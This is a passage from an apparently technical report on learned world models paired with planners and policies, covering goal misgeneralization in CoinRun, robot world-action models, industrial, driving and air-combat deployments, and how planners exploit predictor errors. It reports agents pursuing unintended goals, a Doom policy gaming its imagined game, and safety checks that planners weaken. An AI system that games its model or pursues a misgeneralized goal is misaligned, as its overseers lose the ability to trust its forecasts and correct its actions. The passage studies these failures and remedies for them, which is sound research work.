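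Such tests can mislead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

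Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization: in new conditions, an agent keeps its abilities but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. This differs from ordinary incompetence, and it also differs from reward hacking, since the reward function in CoinRun was correct. To define it precisely, they compare how well the agent's path fits two hypotheses, that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following a mechanical rule. Behavior counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the goal hypothesis fits better.

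The critic was also wrong. The reward was for coins, but the critic gave high values to states near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stopped at the wall. Instead, it had learned to go right, and in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept running and passed through.

Varying the coin's position during training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in only 2% of levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their worst-case regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the best it could have got. In theory this rules out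 the failure, but in practice it only reduced it.

Nobody appears to have published the coin test on an agent trained in imagination. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned with PPO, a common model-free method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that agents' scores fell on simplified versions of Atari games, often because the agents had relied on shortcuts such as tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They did not test Dreamer either. The coin test would be easy to run on DreamerV3, since Hafner and colleagues already trained it on CoinRun.

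There is good reason to expect the same failure. If the coin is always beside the end wall in the training data, a reward predictor that assigns reward to reaching the wall fits that data as well as one that assigns it to reaching the coin. If the predictor learns the wall, the actor will train in imagination on the wrong reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that when a planner has a biased reward model, better predictions of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently.

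Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a PPO agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. Dreamer may have an advantage here because it is trained to reconstruct the screen, so its state should retain the coin unless the model leaves it out, as happened with the Pong ball. A developer could then give the reward predictor an image with the coin in the middle of the level and check the predicted reward before running the agent. This would catch an error in the reward predictor, but not one that arose later in the actor.

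### World-action models

Dreamer 4 predicts and acts with one transformer but shields the predictions from the task. A newer family of robot systems, world-action models, removes the shield. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a prominent example built on a video generator. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) sets out its procedure:

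1. The network encodes recent camera frames, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. It starts from random noise that stands for both the coming frames and the coming actions over the same stretch of time.
3. It removes the noise from both together, in several steps, until it has a short video and a matching series of actions.
4. The robot carries out the actions, and real camera frames replace the predicted ones before the next round.

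This procedure doesn't score outcomes or compare plans. The instruction selects the goal, and the weights hold what the network learned about how robots carry out instructions. The video is both a forecast of what will happen and a picture of what the robot is about to do, so it is no longer clear whether the predictor has goals. An older design, UniPi, splits the work between two networks. A video model chooses what the robot will do by predicting a future that fits the instruction, and a second network finds the commands to produce that future.

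This weakens the forecast as a safety check. A network that learned from successful demonstrations tends to generate a video of success, whatever its actions would bring about. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) tests for this problem by fixing all the future actions at zero, letting the network generate the images, and measuring how far the arm appears to move. In a consistent model, the arm should stay still. The models differed in how much movement their images implied, though the test conditions were unlike their final training, which contained only successes.

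Some joint models of video and actions can still generate either one separately. In Unified World Models, actions and video have independent noise levels. *CtrlWAM* (2026) notes that such a model can serve as a policy or as a predictor, depending on its inputs. An engineer can supply a definite action and ask only for the video, which is the action-conditioned forecast that a planner needs. Because the policy and the predictor share weights, further training of the policy can change the forecasts.

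Other designs drop the forecast at run time. According to *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), Fast-WAM learns from video prediction during training but outputs only actions afterwards, which saves computation. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes Cosmos Policy, by contrast, as predicting future states and values along with actions so that it can plan. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), run-time prediction is most useful where it changes consequential decisions, but it cannot verify that a task is complete. Removing it makes a robot faster but leaves a supervisor with no predicted outcome to examine before the robot moves.

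## Where such systems are used: robots, vehicles, industrial plant and weapons

Nearly every system described so far played a game or moved a laboratory arm. The effects of putting a learned predictor inside an optimizer would matter much less if people mostly used such predictors to make forecasts for people to read. It is largely true of industrial control that engineers build learned predictors for a planner or policy to use, as is usually claimed of every field outside language. The claim is only partly true of cars and robots, and mostly false of weather.

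### Industrial plant

The clearest case is a server floor at Google. Dozens of air handling units there cool the servers' hot exhaust air with chilled water and blow it back to the servers, and software sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, gave this job to a planner with a learned model. The model predicts air temperatures and pressures across the floor 30 seconds ahead. It is only a weighted sum of recent readings, recent settings, and conditions that the controller can't change, such as the servers' power use. The planner chooses the settings that minimize

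$$\sum_{\tau}\Big[\sum_{s} q_s\,(x_s[\tau]-x_s^{*})^2+\sum_{c} r_c\,(u_c[\tau]-u_c^{\min})^2\Big]$$

added up over all the units, where $\tau$ runs over the steps of the plan. Here $x_s$ is a predicted temperature or pressure and $x_s^{*}$ is its target, while $u_c$ is a fan speed or valve opening and $u_c^{\min}$ is its lowest permitted value. The first part penalizes missed targets and the second charges for electricity and water. Engineers choose the targets and the weights $q_s$ and $r_c$.

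The planner chooses about 1,200 numbers, two for each unit at each step, which implies a horizon of several minutes. It carries out the first step and plans again 30 seconds later. The engineers limited the range of each setting and how far it could move in one step, because nobody could usefully approve dozens of settings twice a minute.

The team collected enough data to fit the model by making small random changes to the fans and valves for three hours. They fitted a second model to a week of records from the old controllers. This was 56 times as much data, but the planner's costs were about 7% higher with the second model. The old controllers had kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees above the water temperature, so the second model may have learned that relationship instead of the effect of the valves.

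Lazic and colleagues estimate that their controller could save about 9% of the floor's cooling costs, although the old controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the servers were less busy. *Real-Time Control of Sustainable Data Centers* (2026) proposes a two-layer version of the method that also covers flexible workloads and heat recovery.

Fusion researchers in San Diego have used Dreamer's arrangement instead, with a policy trained inside the model. Their machine, DIII-D, is a tokamak, which holds a hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Higher pressure gives more fusion power, but it can also set off a tearing instability, in which the field lines break and the plasma may collapse. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a network that predicts two numbers 25 milliseconds ahead: the normalized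 pressure $\beta$, and a score $T$ between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an instability. The policy sets the heating power and the shape of the plasma, and it trained on the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the threshold $k$ at 0.5, a pressure of 2.3 gives a reward of 2.3 when $T$ is 0.49 and −0.01 when $T$ is 0.51. The policy therefore learned to raise the pressure while keeping $T$ just under the threshold.

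The researchers chose $k$ before each run because 25 milliseconds is too short for anyone to approve a command. They made one run at each of three settings. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end. At 0.2, the most cautious setting, it collapsed. The predictor had given about 300 milliseconds' warning, and the policy responded by commanding less heating, but the power was already at a minimum the researchers had set for another reason. The policy had not been trained with that limit, so good predictions and a cautious objective did not prevent the collapse.

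### Driving

The company comma.ai has trained the steering of openpilot, its driver-assistance system, in a learned simulator. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, fitted the simulator to 400,000 one-minute clips of human driving. The simulator predicts the next camera image from the last two seconds of images and the car's next position. During training it also receives a one-second stretch of the recording from a few seconds later, which lets it work out how a human driver would get from wherever the simulated car has strayed to the place the real car reached.

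The steering policy learns to copy that path. Training uses no reward function and doesn't compare predicted outcomes to find the best one, so the objective comes from the recorded drivers. Goff and colleagues also let only about 700 bits of information pass from the camera network to the steering network, so that the steering network can't steer by flaws in the simulated images.

A policy trained on the recordings alone passed 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests in a separate, hand-built simulator, while the policy trained in the world model passed all 24. The first policy's small errors carried it into positions that human drivers rarely get into, and it had not learned to recover. It still matched unseen recordings more closely than the second policy did. About 500 customers then used the policy trained in the world model for two months. It steered for 52% of the distance they drove, while a conventional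 program controlled the speed and the driver was still responsible for watching the road.

Other driving researchers do attach a planner. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), Drive-WM generates videos of several possible futures and uses a reward computed from the images to select a safer trajectory. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a looser connection, in which the world model's internal state feeds a second network that proposes trajectories. The paper reports tests of this design on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving.

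### One robot model, three uses

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an Nvidia world model for robots on 44,711 hours of first-person video of people doing everyday things. As with V-JEPA 2-AC, most of the video had no record of actions, so they trained another network to compress the change between two successive frames into 32 numbers, and used those numbers as the action. A shorter round of training on a particular robot then replaced them with the robot's real commands.

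They put the finished model to three uses:

- **Testing policies.** The model simulated a robot packing fruit for about 80 seconds at a time, under the control of several versions of a policy, and people scored the videos. The scores tracked real success rates almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.995), but were often too high, because the model is poor at generating subtle failures. An engineer could trust the ranking but not the rates.
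- **Planning.** Five versions of the policy each proposed a movement, and the model predicted a short video of each. A value network estimated how many steps remained until the current part of the task was complete, and the robot carried out the proposal with the fewest. In one set of ten scenes this raised the success rate by 17% over the best single version, and nearly doubled it compared with choosing a proposal at random.
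- **Remote control.** A person with a virtual-reality controller moved a simulated robot, and the model generated what its camera would show.

Only the planning setup has an optimizer that acts at run time without a person. In the remote-control setup, the person supplies all the goals. Testing is in between, since an engineer who always keeps the version with the highest predicted score is doing the same thing as a planner, but slowly and by hand.

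### Air combat

Military programs publish less about their software. In July 2026 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced flights of a modified F-16 fighter controlled by an AI agent. On the first flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the software, and took it back to land, Aerospace America reports. The pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take back control with a switch, according to DARPA (2026). The new agents have to rely on the F-16's ordinary sensors, whereas agents in earlier tests on another aircraft, the X-62A, received perfect information and faced simulations.

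DARPA's *AIR* (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements) program puts prediction and decision-making in separate technical areas. One covers fast models that represent uncertainty and improve with more data, and another covers software that makes tactical decisions in real time. *Lockheed Lands $4.6M AI DARPA Contract*, in Manufacturing Business Technology, reports that Lockheed Martin is using AI to build surrogate models, which are fast approximations of aircraft, sensors, electronic warfare and weapons. It adds that the program is meant to make the government's existing baseline models faster and more accurate.

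The agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation, but DARPA's announcements don't include their reward function or horizon, or how much of that simulation ran on learned models. If engineers wrote the simulator, the agents may well be optimizers, but they would not be an example of a learned world model with an optimizer around it. AIR will probably become such an example, if it isn't already. DARPA also plans to move the software to uncrewed aircraft, which won't have a pilot in the cockpit as a safeguard.

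### Forecasts that people read

Weather forecasting is the clearest exception to the claim. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies national weather services, has run a learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. AIFS predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then takes its own output as input and repeats the process to forecast up to 15 days ahead. This is a rollout, but AIFS is a passive forecaster, and people make decisions such as whether to evacuate a coast. Surya, a similar tool for astronomers that IBM and NASA released in 2025, predicts images of the Sun up to two hours ahead to help warn of solar flares.

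An optimizer can still use forecasts like these later, for example when a power company's software schedules its generators. Lazic and colleagues suggest that the planner for their server floor could similarly use predictions of the conditions it can't control. This is safer than ordinary planning in one respect, because the forecast is the same whatever the planner does. The planner therefore can't find an action that makes the forecast wrong in its favour, although a bad forecast can still produce a bad plan.

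### Robots without a separate predictor

Most industrial robots have no world model. According to Epoch AI, the large majority follow scripted routines or are operated remotely. A welding arm that repeats one path all day, for example, does not need a world model.

Many of the newer, more flexible robots learn by imitation. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how developers train robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter. Somebody operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and developers use the recordings to train a network that maps camera images directly to movements. Many imitation policies make no forecast, but world-action models are a partial exception because they generate a video of the future along with the movements.

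Language models have also recently begun to control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested nine of them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The robot could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. In a side experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the testers had told them it was fragile.

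Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a pretrained controller. Astra, released that September, can specify gripper positions directly, but Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it pauses for seconds before each movement. Longer jobs are even harder, and in a November test with a simulated robot body, none of nine models finished any of 16 complete workflows, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

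Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* describes a test in which researchers had three language models take turns driving a real Toyota Corolla around a car park, with a person ready to brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course of about 150 metres, on its second attempt and at roughly 1.5 kilometres an hour. The goal in all these tests is a written instruction. Any knowledge the model has of the consequences of its actions is in its weights, and there is no separate predictor for an engineer to query.

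### How common each arrangement is

| Use | What the model predicts | Objective | Horizon | Who sets the objective | Role of people during use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-floor cooling | Temperatures, pressures | Meet targets, save power and water | Minutes | Engineers | None per action; limits set beforehand |
| Fusion plasma | Pressure, instability score | High pressure below a threshold | 25 milliseconds | Researchers | None per action; limits set beforehand |
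| comma.ai steering | Camera images, human-like path | Copy that path (no reward) | Seconds | Recorded drivers | Driver supervises |
| DreamDojo, planning | Video of each proposal | Finish the current part of the task | One short video | Researchers | None per action |
| DreamDojo, testing | Video of a full attempt | None in the model | About 80 seconds | Engineers judge | Score the videos |
| AIR air combat | Aircraft, sensors, weapons | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Pilot monitors, can take over |
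| Weather (AIFS) | Atmosphere | None | 15 days | – | Decide what to do |
| Language model driving a robot | No separate prediction | Follow an instruction | One task | User | Varies; a person at the brake in the car |

These are only the published cases, and companies rarely describe the controllers they run. The most common arrangement in industrial robots is still to have no learned predictor. Predictors that take an action as an input probably do usually serve an optimizer, because the main reason to include that input is to compare actions. The same claim is too broad for learned predictors in general, since meteorologists already routinely use passive forecasters to inform people. One exception among predictors with an action input is comma.ai's simulator, which the company used to train a policy without a reward. That policy has steered customers' cars on public roads. When a planner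 or reward-trained policy runs a machine at speed, people influence its behavior by setting the objective and limits before it starts.

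## When the planner exploits the predictor's mistakes

When the warehouse cart first drove through the water, its predictor was right and its reward function was at fault, because failure cost so little. Keep that reward function, but suppose now that the predictor is wrong. It still gives the wet route a 0.9 probability of arrival when the true figure is 0.6. The two values of that route are

$$\text{predicted: } 0.9 \times 10 - 2 = 7 \qquad\qquad \text{real: } 0.6 \times 10 - 2 = 4$$

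The predictor correctly values the dry route at 5.9 but overrates the water route at 7, so the planner sends the cart through the water and loses 1.9 points a trip compared with the dry route. Engineers call this model exploitation, which means that the planner picks a plan because the world model wrongly rates it above a better one. This requires no cunning, because the planner is doing the same calculation as before, and nothing in that calculation distinguishes a good route from an overrated one.

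This can happen even if the predictor isn't biased towards optimism. Suppose a company runs many warehouses like this one and fits a separate predictor in each. Half the predictors put the wet route's probability at 0.9 and half at 0.3, which averages to the true value of 0.6. The wet route scores 7 with the higher estimate and 1 with the lower. Planners choose it only where it scores 7, and those carts earn 3 points a trip less than forecast. Across the company, the chosen routes score 6.45 on average but earn 4.95. The carts would have earned 5.9 if the company had ignored the predictors and kept to the dry floor.

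Because these predictors have no goals, a manager who looks up the wet route before any planner has run gets a figure that is as likely to be too low as too high. But a manager who looks it up only where a planner has chosen it always reads one failure in ten, when the true rate is four in ten. Reading the predicted failure rate before the cart sets off was a good safeguard in the original example, but it is much weaker after a planner has searched through the forecasts to choose the route.

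### The best of many guesses

The more plans the planner compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. Suppose every plan has a true value of 0, and the predictor's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, that prediction averages about 1.5 with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

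*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this overstatement as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $N$ is the number of plans. The approximation is too high for small searches ($2.1\sigma$ for ten plans). By this formula, the size of the errors matters more than the size of the search. Only errors that differ between plans affect the planner's choice, so overrating every plan by 5 points changes nothing.

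So far the search has done no harm, because every plan was worth the same. When plans differ in value, searching usually helps. If the true values also follow a standard normal distribution, the best-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 on average, and half of that is the plan's true value.

The damage comes when the errors are largest for unfamiliar plans, as they usually are in a learned model. Suppose 99% of plans stay on floor that the training data covers. The predictor scores these plans exactly right, and their values follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% cross floor that no cart has driven on and end in a crash, which has a value of −10. Because the predictor has no data for that floor, it gives these plans scores scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 5.

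| Plans searched | Chance that the winner is a crash | Average real value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 27% | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 92% | −9.0 |

A hundredfold increase in search turns a decent planner into one that nearly always crashes, even though the predictor hasn't changed. The predictor would be exactly right on 99% of random plans.

### A policy that put out fireballs

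The best-known case comes from the video game Doom. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scene where the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted a network to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a very small policy entirely inside that network.

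In early runs the policy found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the policy moved in a way that extinguished it, which no movement does in the real game. Such tricks were probably easier to find because the policy also received the predictor's internal memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the memory of the game engine.

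They addressed this by making the imagined game less predictable, using a setting called the temperature that controls how randomly the network samples the next frame. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in the real game. The figures are average survival times with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
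| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the policy survives almost to the end in imagination but does slightly worse than random play in reality. *World Models*, the longer version of the paper, also from 2018, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the sampling never reaches the outcomes in which a monster fires. Any policy would survive there, so the policy could learn nothing from training. The extinguished fireballs are therefore better evidence of exploitation than the first row, which people often cite as the classic example.

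As the temperature rises, the imagined score falls and the real one climbs, until at 1.15 the policy does better in the real game than in the imagined one, because real fireballs fly more predictably. At 1.30 the imagined game is even harder, and the policy learns a less risky strategy, with a lower real score that varies much less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the policies in the real game to choose 1.15, because the imagined scores were highest where the policy was useless.

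### Predicted and real outcomes in robot planners

Jia and colleagues measured the same gap in November 2026 with much larger models. They tested planners like V-JEPA 2-AC's, which score a plan by its predicted distance from a goal picture, so lower is better. For each failed plan, they also ran the predictor on a sequence of actions known to work. If the working sequence has a lower predicted distance than anything the planner tried, the search missed it, and more search may help. If its predicted distance is higher than the failed plan's, the predictor has wrongly ranked the failed plan above one that works.

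On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, nearly all the failures were misjudgements. With a model called DINO-WM, the planner's lowest-cost plan failed in 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, the real cost was higher than the predicted cost, typically by a factor of 2.3. The known solution has a real cost of 0, but the predictor gave it an average cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the plans the planner chose. The errors came from the predicted frames rather than the cost formula. When Jia and colleagues applied the formula to the frames the arm actually reached, it scored a success better than a failure 94% of the time. On predicted frames, it did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

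A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. V-JEPA 2-AC itself showed the same pattern in a simulated kitchen, although most of those tasks only required the hand to reach a position.

By contrast, most of DINO-WM's failures on PushT, in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a table, came from the search. In 29 of 34 failures, the known solution had the lower predicted cost, but the search missed it. The larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. Jia and colleagues then kept the task and planner the same and stored the predictor's weights less and less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, 91% of DINO-WM's failures were misjudgements by the predictor. So whether failures on the same task come mostly from the search or the predictor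 can depend on how good the predictor is.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found similarly mixed results with the same two models. On a maze task with JEPA-WM and a small search, the planner's last batch contained a plan that worked in 90% of episodes, but the top-scored plan worked in only 56%, compared with 34% for a plan drawn at random from the batch. Choosing by score was therefore better than choosing at random, but it still missed many successful plans. Even so, a wider search raised single-plan success on PushT from 12.5% to 67.4%, and replanning raised success in the maze from 77% to 91%.

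Other groups have looked for exploitation and found little. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and real returns when a planner swings up a two-link pendulum, and credits the short horizon and constant replanning. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its return, by about 2.1 points at a horizon of 10 steps and about 2.5 at 30. A planner that follows the model's gradients, and so might exploit its errors, overestimated hardly more than the others. Most of the overestimation came from a value function that the team had deliberately fitted to give high estimates.

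An engineer can't determine which of these situations applies from an ordinary accuracy test, because it checks predictions for plans that no planner chose. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) calls optimization against the model the most stringent test of the model's reliability and notes that such optimization can reveal errors that passive validation misses.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

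Could a sufficiently good predictor avoid the problem altogether? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from Edinburgh and Stanford published in May, proves that the answer is almost always no, under a strict definition. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ when the environment follows transition model $T$. Two transition models $T$ and $T'$, such as reality and a learned predictor, are exploitable for a task and a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

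$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Two policies form an exploitable pair when their predicted values put them in the opposite order from their real values. The cart's two routes are an example. The wet route has a predicted value of 7 but a real value of 4, while the other route's value is 5.9 in both cases. If the wet route's true probability were 0.8, its real value would be 6. The prediction would still be off by a full point, but the pair would not be exploitable because the wet route would have the higher value in reality too.

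By the main theorem, reality and the predictor are exploitable as a pair on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning a policy and all others whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. There are two exceptions. In the first, every policy has the same value, either in reality or under the predictor. In the second, reality and the predictor rank all policies identically, as they would if the predictor were value equivalent for every policy.

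The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities. Suppose the cart chooses both a route and a speed. Raising the probability of the wet route by $x$ and the probability of driving fast by $y$ changes the real value by $3x + y$ and the predicted value by $x + 3y$. Both values rise with $x$ and with $y$, but if $x = -0.01$ and $y = 0.01$, the real value falls by 0.02 while the predicted value rises by 0.02. Such a step exists wherever the two values have different directions of steepest improvement. The paper proves that if these directions agree throughout the open set, the two rankings are identical.

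These reversals also occur among nearly optimal policies. Changing the best policy's action probabilities very slightly lowers its value only slightly, so the policies whose value is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best contain an open set, and the theorem applies to them too. If the policies are nearly optimal in reality, a reversal can lower the real value by at most $\varepsilon$. But a planner produces policies that are nearly optimal according to the predictor, and among those the real loss can be far larger.

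Since tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if both of the gaps in the definition exceed $\varepsilon$. The cart's gaps are 1.9 and 1.1, so it counts for any tolerance below 1.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper then gives the longest horizon at which this cannot happen:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

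Here $\delta$ is the model error, the most by which the predictor can misstate the probability of any set of next states, in its worst state and for its worst action. The horizon is the effective one, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 1, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$:

- A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of $1 + 10 = 11$ steps.
- A model error of 0.0001 gives $1 + 100 = 101$ steps.

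Planning about ten times further ahead requires reducing the predictor's error by a factor of a hundred. DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps, which would require a prediction error of about 0.000009.

The result is that severe partly because the tolerance is fixed at one point, which is 9% of the maximum possible return over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the maximum return, the same formula gives about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

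The paper acknowledges some of the limits of these results. They cover only finite sets of states and actions that the system observes fully, which excludes a robot with a camera. They prove that a badly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that a planner will find it. A predictor that ranks the two worst routes in the warehouse in the wrong order is exploitable by this definition, but the mistake doesn't affect a planner that always takes the best route. The safe horizon is also a worst case over all predictors with a given error, and an engineer can't measure $\delta$ from test data, because $\delta$ also covers states that the robot has never visited. The theorems do show that improving the predictor won't eventually make it unexploitable unless it becomes perfect.

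### Penalties for uncertainty

Most remedies try to keep the planner away from plans that the predictor knows little about. The usual tool is an ensemble like the one in PETS. Its predictors $\hat f_1, \dots, \hat f_M$ learn from the same data but with different random starts or samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the standard formula for their disagreement, in which $\mu$ is the average prediction:

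$$u(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\lVert \hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\rVert^2$$

MOPO, a 2020 method by Yu and colleagues for learning from a fixed set of recordings, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty $u$ from each imagined reward $r$, so the policy trains on $r - \lambda u$. MOReL, introduced the same year by Kidambi and colleagues, instead ends the rollout in a dead-end state if an imagined step is too uncertain, which discourages the policy from taking such steps.

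Suppose five predictors estimate the wet route's probability of arrival as 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. The average is still 0.9, so the route still scores 7 before the penalty. For simplicity, the penalty here applies to the return for the whole trip. The five returns have a variance of 1.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the wet route's score drops to 5.8, and the planner takes the dry route at 5.9, provided that all five predictors predict the same return for the dry route. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the wet route scores 6.4, so the planner takes it instead.

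The method assumes that the predictors disagree where they are wrong. If all five learned from drivers who crossed only on days when the floor was barely damp, they may all predict 0.9, and the penalty would be zero. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that ensemble variance can also mix model uncertainty with real randomness in the environment. Penalizing that variance would steer the planner away from a route with a random outcome even when its odds are well known.

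The strength of the penalty is hard to set. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tried several on ANYmal, a four-legged robot (this is the roboticist Marco Hutter, not AIXI's Marcus Hutter). Their ensemble of five networks did well at the first part of the job, since its disagreement rose along with its actual error. They then trained walking policies in imagination and tested them outside the model:

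- With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in imagination and failed badly in the test. The robot collided with things or couldn't walk.
- With $\lambda$ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still.
- With $\lambda$ at 1, it walked.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated the experiment and also found that a stronger penalty narrows the gap between imagined and tested reward but lowers the imagined reward. A narrow gap is a poor target on its own, because a robot that never moves is easy to predict. As with the temperature in Doom, an engineer can find the right penalty strength only by testing outside the model. Li and colleagues later trained a walking policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot, without a physics simulator, and ran it on the hardware.

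*HaWMPO* (2026), a newer, related method, trains a separate network to score how reliable each imagined rollout is. That network is also learned, so a policy trained against its scores could in principle exploit its mistakes too.

### Shorter rollouts and narrower searches

Another remedy is to keep rollouts short, so that errors have less time to build up. If each step has a 1% chance of permanently diverging from reality, 15% of rollouts will have diverged after 16 steps and 63% after 100. Dreamer limits these errors by using 16-step rollouts that start from stored moments of real experience.

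Short rollouts work only if single-step predictions are accurate, and they leave out whatever comes later, such as the cart's reward at the end of the dry route. A value function usually fills this gap, but it is also learned, so the planner can exploit its errors too. Shortening the rollouts also wouldn't correct the wet route's false 0.9, because that route is only two steps long.

In long imagined rollouts of a robot arm, the video model in *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sometimes showed a successful grasp where the real attempt failed, and training then rewarded the failing actions. The researchers therefore started some imagined rollouts close to the grasp, especially at points where the current policy had been failing, so that the model had less to predict before that point. Together, these shorter rollouts, a steadier video model and a round of fresh data raised average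 success on a set of simulated tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in the simulator with the same number of trials reached 44.6%. These results don't show how much the shorter rollouts contributed on their own.

Designers can also limit which plans the planner considers. *Back on Track* (2026) draws candidate plans from directions that recorded actions support, and reports that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a trained policy proposes the candidates and the world model picks one. Success peaked at sixteen candidates, whereas a planner without the policy scores hundreds.

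Jia and colleagues went furthest by removing the predictor from the decision. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, they retrieved the 30 recorded movements that best matched the hand's start and goal positions. When the world model chose among the 30, the arm succeeded in 84 or 87 tasks, depending on the model. When the arm instead carried out the average of the 30, it succeeded in 127. On PushT, where the exact path matters and the predictor is good, averaging did much worse than planning.

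All these methods need recorded data that already includes something close to a good plan. They therefore give up the main advantage of search, which is finding plans nobody has tried.

### Fresh real data

The most direct remedy is to let the planner act and retrain the predictor on what happens. This works well for overrated plans, because the robot will try them next. It doesn't correct underrated plans, which is why the cart in the earlier example stopped taking the dry route for good after a few unlucky trips.

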